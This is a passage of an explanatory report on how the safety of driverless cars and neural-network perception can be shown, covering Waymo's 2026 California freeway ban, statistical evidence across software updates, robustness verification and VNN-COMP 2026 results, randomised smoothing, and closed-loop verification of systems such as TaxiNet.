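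Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) says the recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the cars returned to freeways in July. Waymo widened its service area in California in August and added freeway rides in Austin in September.

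On 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV said these incidents came after an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions after May.

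Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and called them "largely isolated incidents". It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, though it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Its taxis still run on surface streets. The ban has no end date and was still in force on 19 November. To have it lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them properly.

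Waymo's low crash rate does little to answer the DMV, because it is based on 271.3 million miles that exclude freeway driving. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Crash reports would not have given much warning either. When Waymo withdrew from Phoenix's freeways in May, federal data listed no crash there connected with freeway construction. If a car drives through a closed lane and misses the workers, the crash count doesn't change, even though the car put them in danger.

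Phil Koopman, the safety engineer who objected to judging cars by total deaths alone, has also criticized Waymo's published totals. According to Infobae, he argues that such dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases. Waymo's totals do show whether its cars hurt fewer people overall, which matters to the public, but they can't establish that the cars obey a particular rule. To check that, engineers have to count the situations in which the rule applies and the times the cars broke it. The DMV's condition for lifting the ban is closer to this kind of evidence than to a crash rate.

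Engineers need the same count to test a repair. Suppose that a car wrongly enters one work zone in 200, and engineers install an update that does nothing. The car would still have a 37% chance of getting through the next 200 work zones without an error. The engineers would need about 600 successes in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate had fallen at all. Those 600 work zones would also have to be reasonably different from one another. Three cars running the same software entered the same closure on 5 November. If all three had avoided it, that would have been little better evidence than one success. Engineers can stage many more such encounters on a test track or in simulation than the fleet would meet in a few weeks of driving, but the staged ones are useful only if they resemble real roadworks.

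### New software, old miles

The rule of three assumes that the failure rate is the same in every mile. Waymo changes its software regularly, so its 271.3 million miles were driven by many versions. Only the miles driven since the last update are direct evidence about the current one. Older miles count to the extent that the update did not change the relevant behaviour, which is difficult to establish for a neural network. The experiment with copies of the retinal network showed that retraining can change how a network handles unfamiliar images while its test score stays the same.

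A combined average also rises slowly when a new version is worse. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles, it would cause three or four additional crashes over 5 million miles, but the average over the whole record would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69.

Waymo says it combines the versions because recent miles make up most of the total and dividing the record would leave too few crashes in each part to analyse. It adds that researchers who study emergency braking routinely combine data on several manufacturers' products. Combining versions is reasonable for judging whether a technology has reduced crashes so far, but it is less useful for deciding whether to allow next month's version on the road. For that decision, Waymo relies on a separate assessment before each release and later checks the assessment against the crash record.

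How much evidence an update invalidates depends on how common the harm is. The table applies the rule of three to a new version with no earlier miles counted, assuming the fleet drives 100 million miles in six months, as Waymo's recently did.

| Event | Human rate | Miles needed without an event | Driving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million | Less than two days |
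| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million | Under four weeks |
| Death | 1.10 per 100 million miles | 273 million | About 16 months |

A large fleet can therefore quickly show that a new version injures fewer people than human drivers do, though it will need somewhat longer than the table suggests because some injury crashes will occur. Waymo's totals for December and June support this. They imply about 61 injury crashes in the latest 100 million miles, or 0.6 per million, slightly below the earlier rate of 0.71. The implied number of serious crashes did not rise, although Waymo leaves out cases for which it does not yet have a police report.

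Discarding all the old miles after every update would be too strict, since many updates change very little and some remove known dangers. Actuaries have a compromise called credibility weighting, which the 2026 paper on insurance pricing applies to driverless cars that move into new operating conditions:

estimate = Z × (rate in the fleet's own record) + (1 − Z) × (rate assumed without that record)

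Z lies between 0 and 1, and is lower when the record is short or comes from different conditions. With Waymo's injury rate of 0.67, the human rate of 3.77 as the starting assumption, and Z = 0.8, the estimate is 1.29. When Waymo first started driving on freeways, a cautious insurer might have used a much lower Z for freeway driving, even if the cars had already driven many miles on surface streets. The formula shows how much the record is discounted, but someone still has to judge how similar the old software and roads are to the new ones.

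Waiting for a clean record on deaths is impractical. A company would have to leave its software unchanged for about 16 months, without fixing defects like the ones involving school buses and work zones.

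## Can the robustness of a neural network be proven?

Engineers could repeat a mathematical proof for every new version of the software without driving for 16 months each time, and the proof would cover every input in a defined set, including those nobody had thought to test. Researchers most often try to prove that a neural network is locally robust, meaning that no small change to a given input changes the network's answer.

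### What a proof has to show

Suppose a network gives an image x a score s(k, x) for each class k, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit", and answers with the class that has the highest score. It correctly puts a certain photograph x in class c. An engineer picks a limit ε on how far any one pixel may change. The network is locally robust at x if

s(c, x′) > s(k, x′) for every other class k and every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

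Brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, so ε = 2/255 lets each colour value move up or down by up to two steps. Even a tiny image with 3,072 colour values then has 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, altered versions, which is too many to test one by one. A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether the network is robust to all of them at once.

Most units in an image network add up their weighted inputs to get a number z, then output ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive z unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If z has the same sign for every allowed image, the unit is easy to analyse because it follows a single straight-line formula. If the sign can change, the verifier has two cases to consider.

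Once the verifier has fixed the sign for every unit, the scores are linear functions of the pixels, and standard methods quickly find the worst image. But n undecided units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

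### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, and two ReLU units:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The task is to prove that y ≤ 1. This is true because y is the absolute value of x, but a verifier has to derive this from the units.

The simplest method, interval bounds, keeps only the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and their sum, y, lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is loose because the method allows x and −x to both be 1, which can't happen.

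Linear bounds avoid this by keeping track of how each unit depends on x. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its endpoints, so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x terms cancel, which completes the proof. In a larger network, a verifier carries such formulas from layer to layer, a method called bound propagation.

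A third way is to split the problem by the sign of x. If x is positive or zero, the second unit outputs 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1.

Linear bounds on their own sometimes fail. Change the network to

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

The largest value of y is now 0.5, at x = 0.5. Suppose the task is to prove that y ≤ 0.6. The network subtracts the second unit, so the verifier needs a lower bound for it, and ReLU(z) ≥ αz is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1. The best choice turns out to be α = 1/4:

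y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (2x − 1)/4 = 0.75

This bound is tighter than the interval bound of 1 but still too high. Splitting into two cases by the sign of 2x − 1 solves the problem. If x is below 0.5, the second unit outputs 0 and y = ReLU(x), which is less than 0.5. Otherwise y = x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x, which is at most 0.5.

### Branch and bound

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses the same steps on networks with millions of weights. It computes linear bounds for the whole network, and if they show that the correct class always scores highest, the proof is complete. Otherwise, it picks a unit whose sign is undecided, splits the problem into two cases, one for each sign, and computes tighter bounds for each. It continues until it has proven every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. This procedure is called branch and bound.

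The α in the name stands for the adjustable slopes, such as the 1/4 above, which the program tunes with gradients, as training tunes weights. The β stands for further adjustable numbers that build the condition of each split, such as "2x − 1 is negative", into the bounds. A graphics processor handles many subproblems at the same time, but 30 levels of splits can produce a billion of them. If the verifier runs out of time, it has not established whether the network is robust.

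### The 2026 competition

Developers of verifiers test them against one another every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, earns none if it reaches no answer, and loses 150 for an incorrect result. The organisers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost and rescale the points so that the best tool on each set of tasks gets 100.

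α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400. Second place, with 2,278.6, went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months using an AI coding assistant, Claude Code.

The winner solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. This share is somewhat inflated by 1,080 tasks on tiny networks that classify sentences, all of which the winner solved. Without them, its share is 91%. In 1,182 of the 3,164 solved tasks, the tool found a counterexample, which shows that the network violates the property being checked. The table shows the winner's results on seven sets of tasks. The last column gives figures for an earlier version of the same tool, from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

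| Tasks | Weights | Inputs | Proven | Counter-example | Unsolved | Unsolved in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| LSNC-ReLU, stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet, slightly larger photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 | 25 |
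| ViT, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 75 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 | 2 |
| VGG16, full-size photographs | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The winner solved every task on the two control problems in the table. It solved 460 of the 600 CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT tasks, or 77%. It would probably do better on photographs chosen at random, because these 600 tasks exclude images on which a simple linear bound could prove the network robust.

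Since 2025, the number of unsolved tasks has fallen from 71 to 40 on CIFAR-100 but risen from 2 to 9 on the traffic signs. The other results in the table barely changed. The comparison is rough because the two competitions did not use exactly the same tasks. The 2025 winner solved 95% of that year's main track, but the track left out several of the harder sets, including ViT and the traffic signs.

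The largest network in the competition was VGG16, with 138 million weights. The winner proved all 18 properties, though some allow only a single pixel to change. Alpamayo R1, the driving model that swerved in synthetic fog, has about 70 times as many weights as VGG16.

A network's design can also make it hard to verify. The ViT networks have only roughly 70,000 weights, yet the winner failed on 77 of their 200 tasks. They are transformers, the design behind most recent AI models, and transformers multiply some of their internal values together. Linear bounds are looser for such products than for ReLU units. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 ViT tasks, but these proofs are hard to trust. ACT gave 10 incorrect results on other tasks, and the people who set the ViT tasks had mostly removed the images with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed.

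The traffic sign results are the most discouraging for road safety. The networks classified between 82% and 96% of German signs correctly, but the winner could not prove robustness on any of the 45 tasks and found a counterexample in 36 of them.

Ladner and colleagues included a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which gives a sense of how much of this depends on splitting. It looks for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits. It solved 1,551 tasks, about half as many as the winner. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 properties, while the winner proved 139.

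Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Certified training reduces both the error on each training example and a bound on the worst error for nearby inputs. This usually lowers accuracy. The table shows three networks that the competition report describes as state of the art.

| Images | Limit on change (ε) | Classified correctly | Also proven robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
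| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as "cat" and "lorry", and good ordinary networks classify more than 95% of them correctly. Checking the certified networks was also slow. Across six of them, α,β-CROWN did not finish 2,994 of 60,000 checks within 1,000 seconds each. The unfinished checks alone took about 35 days of computing.

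### Collision advice for aircraft

ACAS Xu, the field's best-known success, is a system that warns unmanned aircraft of a possible collision and advises them to turn. Its designers calculated in advance how good each manoeuvre would be in each situation and stored the scores in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for an aircraft's computer. Researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, and together they take up less than 3 megabytes.

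Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five options, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. In 2017, Katz and colleagues wrote ten requirements for these networks and built a verifier, Reluplex, to check them. Under one requirement, a certain network must advise a strong right turn if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. They proved that it does for every combination of distances, angles and speeds in the stated range.

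Some of their checks took days and others never finished. Today's best tools can check all 186 combinations of network and requirement, often in a few seconds each. In 47 of the 186, the network violates the requirement. Most of these violations are of a rule that "clear of conflict" must never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Breaking that rule may cause needless turns more often than collisions, but ordinary tests could easily have missed these violations.

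The problem is much easier with only five inputs. A verifier can cut each input's range into ten parts, which gives 100,000 small boxes, and linear bounds are tight inside a small box. The same cuts on a 3,072-value image would give 10³⁰⁷² boxes.

The lookup table helped just as much, because it gave the researchers a reference for what the network should do. They could write requirements for whole regions of situations, such as "close and approaching from the left", using quantities that have a physical meaning. No such table exists for recognising pedestrians, so researchers usually verify only the local robustness of image networks, which means that the answer stays the same for images close to a labelled photograph. Even for ACAS Xu, the proofs cover the advice in each situation but not whether aircraft that follow it will stay apart.

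### The program that runs is not quite the one in the proof

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216, because there is no room for the last digit. So (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1. The result depends on the order of the operations, which differs between processors.

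Most verifiers treat the network as if it used exact real numbers. Rounding can undermine their proofs in two ways. Rounding errors in the verifier's own calculations can make it accept a false bound. The program that runs in the car also rounds, so it computes a slightly different function from the one the verifier analysed.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used floating-point errors to construct adversarial images for networks that a verifier had certified. A verifier can avoid mistakes in its own calculations by always rounding its bounds outwards, but *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that this is not enough, because the proof still describes the network under exact arithmetic, not the network as it runs on a computer. The paper demonstrates the problem with networks whose answers depend on the order and precision of the computer's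 operations, which misled every verifier tested.

The competition's organisers ran into the same difficulty in 2025, when they found that a counterexample could work on one machine and fail on another. They therefore scored the tools twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. Kaulen and colleagues report that the tool NNV got 100 points on CIFAR-100 in the exact scoring and 0 with the tolerance, when 19 of its claimed proofs counted as wrong. For 2026, the organisers checked every counterexample with one fixed version of the software and let only exact ones count against another tool's proof. They acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the machine.

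For a carmaker that trains its own network, rounding is probably a minor risk compared with fog or glare. Rounding errors are usually tiny, so they matter only when two scores are almost tied, and engineers can use the verifier to prove that the correct class wins by more than any likely error. Rounding is a more serious problem if the network comes from a supplier that might have tampered with it. The 2020 paper recommends modelling the rounding in both the verifier and the running program, or avoiding the problem by using networks that calculate with whole numbers.

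Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026, including the winner, produced at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect. One tool produced 955 incorrect results because of a bug introduced at the last minute. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

### Proof by adding noise

Branch and bound has to follow the calculation through every layer, so it scales poorly to large networks. Randomised smoothing uses only the network's answers. It adds different random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each, and gives the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out the method's exact robustness guarantee in 2019.

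The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. Let p_A be the probability that the network gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The majority answer then stays the same for any change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here, the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

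The formula holds for any network. If an attacker changes the image by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by d. When d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the probabilities cannot change much, whatever the network does with each copy. In the worst case, the top answer's probability falls by d/σ, measured in standard deviations of a normal distribution, and the runner-up's rises by the same amount, so the two are equal when d = R.

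Take σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01:

R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

This is a very small change for a full-size photograph with 150,528 colour values. If it is spread evenly, each value can move by 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps. It is also too small to turn a single black pixel white, which requires a distance of √3 ≈ 1.73. A sticker on a stop sign changes the image by far more than the guarantee covers.

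Smoothing also reduces accuracy, because the network has to recognise objects through heavy noise. Cohen and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. With σ = 0.25, the system classified 67% of the images correctly, and 49% were guaranteed to stay correct under changes of up to 0.5. With σ = 0.5, it classified 57% correctly, and 37% were guaranteed to stay correct under changes of up to 1. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised the guaranteed share for changes of up to 0.5 from 49% to 71% by using an image generator to remove most of the noise before classifying each copy.

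The greatest cost is computing time. Nobody knows p_A exactly, so the system has to estimate it from a sample, and Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image. Suppose all n copies get the same answer. By the rule of three, p_A is then at least 1 − 3/n with 95% confidence. With σ = 0.5 and the rest of the probability assigned to the runner-up, the guaranteed distance is

| Noisy copies | p_A at least | R |
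|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 1.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.99997 | 2.01 |

A thousand times more computing therefore only about doubles the distance. A car with one camera that takes 30 frames per second would have to run its network 3 million times per second to use 100,000 copies of each frame. Running it once on the original image would lose the guarantee, which applies only to the majority answer across the copies. A hospital that has several minutes for each mammogram could use far more copies than a car, but it would have to accept the loss of accuracy.

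### Are small pixel changes the wrong test?

Many researchers object that local robustness has little to do with how perception fails on the road or in a clinic. Fog and low sun change most pixels by much more than two steps, and a sticker changes a few pixels completely. A network could therefore be proven locally robust on every photograph in its test set and still miss a pedestrian in fog.

In medicine, robustness can be undesirable. Early breast cancer sometimes appears as a group of tiny calcium specks, and faint ones might differ from the surrounding tissue by only a few brightness steps. If ε is larger than that difference, a network that is robust at a healthy image must give the same answer after the specks appear. Engineers would have to choose ε small enough to exclude every change that matters to a radiologist, but nobody has a list of those changes.

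The objection applies to the set of images that researchers usually choose, however, and not to the methods of proof. A verifier can handle other sets if someone can describe them mathematically. A crude model of fog, for example, mixes the photograph x with a uniform grey g:

x(t) = (1 − t)x + tg

All the pixels now depend on one number, t, so the verifier can split the range of t into small pieces, as it does with the inputs of ACAS Xu. But the proof covers only this kind of fog. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a useful model would need the distance to everything in the scene.

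Results on realistic changes are still modest. In one set of tasks in the 2026 competition, a camera in a room can move by about 10 micrometres or turn by 0.00025 degrees. A car at 30 mph covers 10 micrometres in less than a millionth of a second. The winner solved 99 of these 100 tasks. Another set uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits. The winner solved all 72 tasks, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for 8. The proofs cover whatever the generator can produce, but someone still has to test whether that resembles the variation in real handwriting.

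Smoothing has gone further with rotation. In 2021, Linyi Li and colleagues adapted it to changes such as rotation and blur, and could guarantee the correct answer for 30.4% of ImageNet photographs under any rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction. A real camera might rotate this much, but a car would need the guarantee to cover far more images.

Proofs are more useful where engineers can state a requirement in physical terms. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, contributed networks that predict how long a mechanical part will last. Some of its requirements are that the prediction must move in the right direction when a sensor reading changes, or stay within a certain range under given conditions. The winner settled all 62 tasks, proving that the requirement held in 45 and finding counterexamples in 17.

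Whichever changes the engineers choose, each proof about an image network starts from a particular photograph, so a proof for a photo of one pedestrian doesn't cover a photo of another. The 66% in the table of certified networks is an average over 10,000 test images, so it is a statistical result like any other test score.

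## Can the whole vehicle be verified, and not only the network?

Even if engineers could prove that a network always estimates a car's position in its lane to within some margin, they would still have to show that the car stays in the lane. The car drives in a closed loop, so each error changes the position from which the camera takes the next image. Tests on separate images can't measure the effects of errors in that loop.

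### How errors add up

Let p be the car's distance from the lane centre in metres, and let e be the error in the network's estimate of p. At each step, the controller steers back by half the estimated distance:

next p = p − ½(p + e) = ½p − ½e

Suppose the car starts in the centre of its lane with 0.9 metres to spare on each side. A single error of 1 metre moves it 0.5 metres off centre, and correct estimates then halve that distance at every step. If the same error repeats, the distance grows to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.94 metres, so the car leaves its lane at the fourth step. If the errors alternate between left and right, the car stays within 0.5 metres of the centre. All of these errors are the same size, so their average size can't be used to distinguish repeated errors from alternating ones. Averaging has the same problem with missed frames.

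### Searching for failures in simulation

Bennaceur and colleagues' search for braking failures in CARLA used scenario-based testing, in which a simulator runs many variations of one situation. A search program can use the results to choose the next variation, especially if they show how close each run came to failure and not only whether it failed.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a runway or taxiway. Its network uses an image from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it. The team ran more than 4,000 tests in a flight simulator, varying the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the line in 10 seconds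 and stay there. It did so in 55.2% of runs and left the runway entirely in 9.1%.

Some causes of failure were easy to guess, such as dim light in the early morning and a crossing where another runway interrupts the markings. The aircraft also did badly on clear, bright afternoons. The team suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the image after noon, and when they switched off shadows in the simulator, the problem disappeared. They reran the failures with the true position in place of the network's estimate, and the aircraft met the requirement every time, so perception had caused all the failures. With the best network retrained on more varied images, the aircraft left the runway in only 0.6% of runs, but it still failed at the crossing.

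### Making rare crashes common

Random test runs are enough for a system that fails almost half the time, but they are very inefficient for a car that crashes once in hundreds of thousands of drives. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the test and then corrects the result for the change.

Suppose that another car cuts in dangerously on one drive in 10,000, and that the car under test crashes in 5% of those cases. The true rate is 5 crashes per million drives, so an ordinary simulation needs about 20 million drives to record 100 crashes. If testers make the cut-in happen on every second drive, they need only 4,000. Cut-ins are now 5,000 times as common as on the road, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash:

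(100 × 1/5,000) / 4,000 = 5 per million

The method gives the same result with 5,000 times fewer drives, but it speeds up testing only for the events that testers made more common. If the car also hits stationary lorries once in a million drives, the 4,000 drives would almost certainly not include such a crash.

In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues published the best-known version of this method in *Nature*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to teach simulated drivers when to make a dangerous manoeuvre. Most driving is uneventful, and such a program learns almost nothing from it, so the team removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones. They then drove a real automated car on test tracks while feeding simulated traffic into its software. The method measured the car's safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than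 ordinary driving would have. At a factor of 10,000, the 8.8 billion miles in the RAND calculation would fall to 880,000.

The speed-up depends on guessing which manoeuvres the car handles badly. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) therefore adapts the traffic to the car being tested. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) uses a continuous measure of risk to guide learning, because crashes alone give feedback too rarely.

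### Does the simulator resemble the road?

An accelerated test estimates the crash rate in simulated traffic. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common on real roads as the testers assume, the estimate for that kind of crash will be half the true rate, no matter how many simulated drives they run. The simulated images may also lack things that confuse the network on a real street, such as dirt on the lens.

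The most direct check is to repeat simulated tests with a real car, as another team led by Daniel Fremont did on a Californian test track in 2020. Of the tests that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. Simulation was therefore a good way to choose what to test on the track. But about one in 15 tests that passed in simulation failed with the real car, so engineers who need failure rates below one in 10,000 can't rely on simulation alone.

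### Proving that the car stays safe

Reachability analysis calculates the set of all states the vehicle could be in after each step, whereas a simulation follows one path at a time. If none of these sets includes a collision or a lane departure, the vehicle is safe from every starting point covered. The exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so the program replaces them with simpler, larger ones. That keeps the proof valid, but the sets can grow at each step until they include a crash that could never happen.

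The lane example is simple enough to prove by hand. Assume the network's error is never larger than E, and that the car starts within E of the centre. Then

|next p| ≤ ½|p| + ½|e| ≤ ½E + ½E = E

The car is still within E after one step, and the same argument applies to every later step. With E = 0.5 metres, it therefore always stays within its 0.9 metres of room.

The assumed limit E is a perception contract, so the proof involves no images. Engineers can prove that even a complicated controller is safe under such a contract. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025), for example, calculates the worst effect that bounded perception errors can have over time. But only data can show how reliably the real network's errors stay within E. If 3,000 independent images contain no violation, the rule of three still allows a rate of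 up to one violation per 1,000 images. At 20 images per second, that could mean an average of one every 50 seconds.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* shows what happens when a contract doesn't hold, using simulations of a car following another vehicle in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With real perception networks, it crashed or left its lane in 45, all of them in fog or rain.

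The team then used the contract in reverse while the car was driving. For each estimate from the networks, their software worked out which true states could have produced it, and the controller acted on the most dangerous of them. If the estimated gap was 30 metres but the true gap might have been 22, the car drove as if it were 22. This made 33 of the 45 scenarios safe and lengthened those drives by 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the true state was outside the range the software had calculated. The team had learned this range from data, and it contained the true state in 91.2% of new test data. If the range had always contained the true state, their theorem would have guaranteed safety in all 45 scenarios.

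Contracts are most likely to fail when a vehicle moves to a new environment. Peper, Miao and colleagues therefore attach two probabilities to a guarantee in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025). One is the minimum chance of a safe run if the model of perception is right, and the other is the chance that the model fits the new environment, given data collected there. For example, engineers might report at least a 99% chance of a safe run, with 95% confidence in the model at one site but only 40% at another. So far, the team has tested the method on two simple simulated tasks.

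### What is the chance that TaxiNet fails?

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculated a probability of failure for TaxiNet without analysing its network. They divided the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, then ran the network on 11,108 labelled images to tabulate how often it mistook one band for another. They replaced the camera and network with this table, added simple models of the controller and aircraft, and used a standard program to compute the chance of failure. Failure meant straying more than 8 metres from the line or turning more than 35 degrees from it.

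Their numbers allow a short calculation by hand. An aircraft on the centre line and pointing straight ahead should not turn, but misreadings make it turn right with probability 0.266. It is then to the right of the line and pointing right. From there, it turns back with probability 0.764, continues without turning with probability 0.199, and turns right again with probability 0.037. A second right turn exceeds the 35-degree limit, so the chance of failing this way in the first two steps is

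0.266 × 0.037 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. No single misreading can cause a failure from the centre line, but two in a row can. The network also gets worse as the aircraft strays. It identifies the correct band in 84% of images taken near the centre line, but in only 36% at the far right and 25% at the far left, probably because its training images came mainly from aircraft that were following the line.

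The calculation assumes that the images are representative and that conditions don't change. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, separated bright images from dark ones and found that the network estimated heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case chance of failure over two 20-step stretches for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing straight.

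| Light in the two stretches | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

Engineers would get the pooled figure if they didn't separate the images. Pooling them amounts to assuming that the light changes at random from one step to the next, so the figure is ten times too high for a bright day and much too low for a dark one.

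Both studies also assume that each misreading depends only on the aircraft's position, not on the previous misreading. That assumption is as doubtful here as it was for missed pedestrians. In the extreme case, the network would always repeat its misreading, and any wrong first turn would lead to a failure. The aircraft turns right by mistake with probability 0.266 and left with probability 0.121, so the chance of failure in the first two steps would rise from about 1% to about 39%.

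### Putting a generator in place of the camera

Another approach keeps the images, which a table of misreadings discards, by training a second network to generate the image that the camera would take from each position. Engineers can then treat the generator, the perception network, the controller and the vehicle's motion as one calculation, and bound its output with the methods used for single networks. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) used this approach to show that an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second stays on the runway and returns to the centre.

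Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, used it for a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle. They divided the starting conditions, with distances up to 60 metres from the obstacle and speeds up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. For each cell, they first searched for a crash by simulation. If they found none, they calculated which states the car could reach and worked backwards from a collision to find which states could lead to it. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found crashes in the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided.

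Crashing in 34.6% of the cells is close to the best possible result. At full braking, the simulated car slows by 7.93 metres per second every second, so no controller could stop it in time from about 32% of the starting conditions.

The generator is the weak point. These results cover only grey images of 32 × 32 pixels, and the generator reproduces them poorly, scoring 0.449 on a scale where 1 means identical structure. The team's better generator, for colour images, scored 0.823, and the team has so far decided about 82% of the cells with it. Both generators learned from simulated images, and there is no proof that either reproduces what a real camera would record.

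More accurate perception networks are also harder to verify. In about 10 hours on one graphics processor, the team proved 120 cells safe with a network whose average distance error was 0.38 metres, but only 10 cells with a network whose error was 0.17 metres. A carmaker that wanted a proof might therefore have to accept less accurate perception.

### A proof about driving rules

In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS leaves out perception and specifies how a car should drive if it knows where everyone is. It expresses rules such as "keep a safe distance" and "be careful where you can't see" as formulas. The three proved that no collisions occur if every road user follows these rules.

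The rule for following another car assumes the worst. The car in front brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. The car behind speeds up at rate a during its reaction time ρ, and then brakes at b_min or harder. If the rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f, the smallest safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)
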